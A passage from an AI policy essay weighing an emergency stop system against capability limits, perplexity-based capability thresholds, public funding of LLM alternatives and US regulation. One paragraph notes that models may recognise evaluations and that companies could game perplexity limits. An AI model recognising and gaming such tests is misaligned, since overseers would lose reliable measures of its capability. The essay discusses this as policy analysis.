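Suppose a measure helps only if AGI arrives by 2032. Its net value is

pΔL − C

where p is the probability of AGI by then, Δ is how much the measure lowers the chance of a disaster if AGI does arrive, L is the loss from that disaster, and C is the measure's cost. Let L be $10 trillion, and compare two measures:

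- *An emergency stop system* at every leading laboratory costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. If AGI arrives, it is worth 0.002 × $10 trillion = $20 billion.
- *A two-year limit on capability* costs $100 billion in delayed benefits and lowers the chance by two percentage points. If AGI arrives, it is worth $200 billion.

Each measure breaks even at p = C/(ΔL), which is 5% for the stop system and 50% for the limit. In the next table, the first probability is a corrected version of the confident forecast from the Effective Altruism Forum. The others come from the earlier invented inputs.

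| View | AGI by 2032 | Stop system, net value | Limit, net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme skeptic | 0.6% | −$0.9 billion | −$99 billion |
| Certain of the new-ideas claim | 15% | +$2 billion | −$70 billion |
| 80% confident in it | 26% | +$4.2 billion | −$48 billion |
| 20% confident in it | 59% | +$10.8 billion | +$18 billion |

So a committed follower of Marcus should pay for the stop system, and even the extreme skeptic should if it also prevents $1 billion of ordinary accidents. People will disagree much more about the limit, and the case for it depends heavily on L. If the disaster would cost $20 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 25%, and someone who is 80% confident in the new-ideas claim should just barely accept the limit. Anyone who includes human extinction will use a far larger L or refuse to put a price on extinction.

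A conditional limit is easier to agree on. Suppose companies spend $2 billion now on choosing a threshold and monitoring it, and slow down only if a model reaches it. If the threshold always works when AGI is coming, the net value in billions of dollars is

p(200 − 100) − (1 − p)q(100) − 2

where q is the chance of a false alarm if AGI isn't coming by 2032. With p at 26% and no false alarms, this is +$24 billion instead of −$48 billion. The skeptic expects never to pay the large cost, so signing is cheap. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the value is still +$9 billion, but above about 32% it turns negative. It also falls if the alarm comes too late. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can measure capability well enough.

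### Limiting capability by how well a model predicts text

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This is a change from the earlier *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence and thought that even a global surveillance regime might fail.

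The suggested measure, which comes from Pachocki, is perplexity. To calculate it, researchers give a model some text and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. (LLMs really use pieces of words.) For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model assigns four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers minimise in the first stage of training, so every company already measures something like it.

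Tracking perplexity has an advantage over limiting computing power, which some people worried about superintelligence prefer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee says that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. A company could build more capable models without using more computing power, but perplexity would reflect much of that gain.

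Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss figures, but objected to basing a limit on them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, but perplexity is measured before that stage begins. A company at the limit could leave the first stage unchanged and spend ten times as much on the second.

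Perplexity also doesn't account for the harness, which the critique of deep learning suggests is a further weakness. A better harness sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the network or its perplexity. If the hybrid claim is right, more of AI's progress will come from components that perplexity doesn't measure. If the new-ideas claim is right, the first AGI may not be a text predictor. A perplexity limit therefore suits the view that networks are enough, and even then it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

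A workable limit would probably have to combine perplexity with tests of the finished system, including its tools. Pachocki allows for this, since by Kaplan's account the limits would use "loss and other measurements". A model may recognise the tests, and companies can train for them, but gaming several measures at once would be harder, especially with evaluators on site.

### Should governments fund alternatives to LLMs?

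The two sides disagree about whether some measures help at all. In 2023 Marcus asked senators to fund systems that could reason about human values, and he considers generative AI a poor foundation for this. In his slides for that year, he imagined a bleak future in which the field "got stuck on LLMs" and never invented anything more reliable. He also suggested that after perhaps three years, black-box systems that can't identify and compensate their sources should lose legal access to copyrighted work. That deadline would have fallen in mid-2026 and given companies a strong financial reason to look for another architecture.

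For someone who fears superintelligence and thinks it requires new ideas, a public programme to find those ideas is close to the worst thing a government could fund. Steven Byrnes warns that whoever finds the missing idea also ends the delay before superintelligence arrives. Marcus could answer that somebody will find the idea eventually, and that a public programme could at least put safety first. That hope is reasonable, but a government can't easily keep a published algorithm from companies with other priorities.

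Governments could avoid most of the conflict by funding a narrower programme of better specifications, proof checkers, verified control software and methods for detecting reasoning shortcuts. These would help with today's hybrids and whatever follows them, and would add much less to a system's general ability than a new learning algorithm would. Some risk remains, because Lean has helped make AI better at mathematics as well as easier to check. The programme would also give Marcus only part of what he wants, because it wouldn't produce a machine that reasons about values.

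### Is it too early to regulate?

OpenAI agrees with Marcus about how powerful current systems are but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. Its *AI progress and recommendations* argues that most uses of AI at around today's level should face minimal extra regulation and no "50-state patchwork", and it treats superintelligence separately. This makes sense if present systems are ordinary products that existing law can handle, but it is less convincing for a model that makes up medical advice on a huge scale.

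Others object mainly to regulation by the states. The American Mind's *We shouldn't let blue states dictate our AI policy* argues that conflicting state experiments would paralyse progress while China moves ahead in unison. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* criticises the order for attacking those laws well before a durable federal framework exists. Fifty different reporting forms would be wasteful, but the remedy is a single federal form, which doesn't currently exist.

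Competition with China is a stronger argument against limits than against reporting. When laboratories asked for a slowdown in September, the Treasury Secretary replied that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the formula above, a limit that only one country observes has a smaller Δ, because someone else may build the dangerous system anyway. Reporting an incident within 72 hours gives a rival almost no advantage.

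Regulation can also protect the companies it is meant to restrain. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million 10%. Marcus called this kind of regulatory capture a "nightmare" in 2023. New York's $500 million threshold reduces the problem by exempting smaller developers, but one of them could still build something dangerous.

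The uncertainty about AGI is a good reason to postpone detailed technical rules, which might fit LLMs but not their successors, but it is a poor reason to postpone hiring the people who would enforce them. In June, Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported an argument for passing GAAIA, an imperfect federal bill, because it would start building the government's capacity, while waiting for a better Congress would delay that work. House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Democrats won both houses in November, so they can now try to write a better bill, but any agency it creates will begin at least half a year later.
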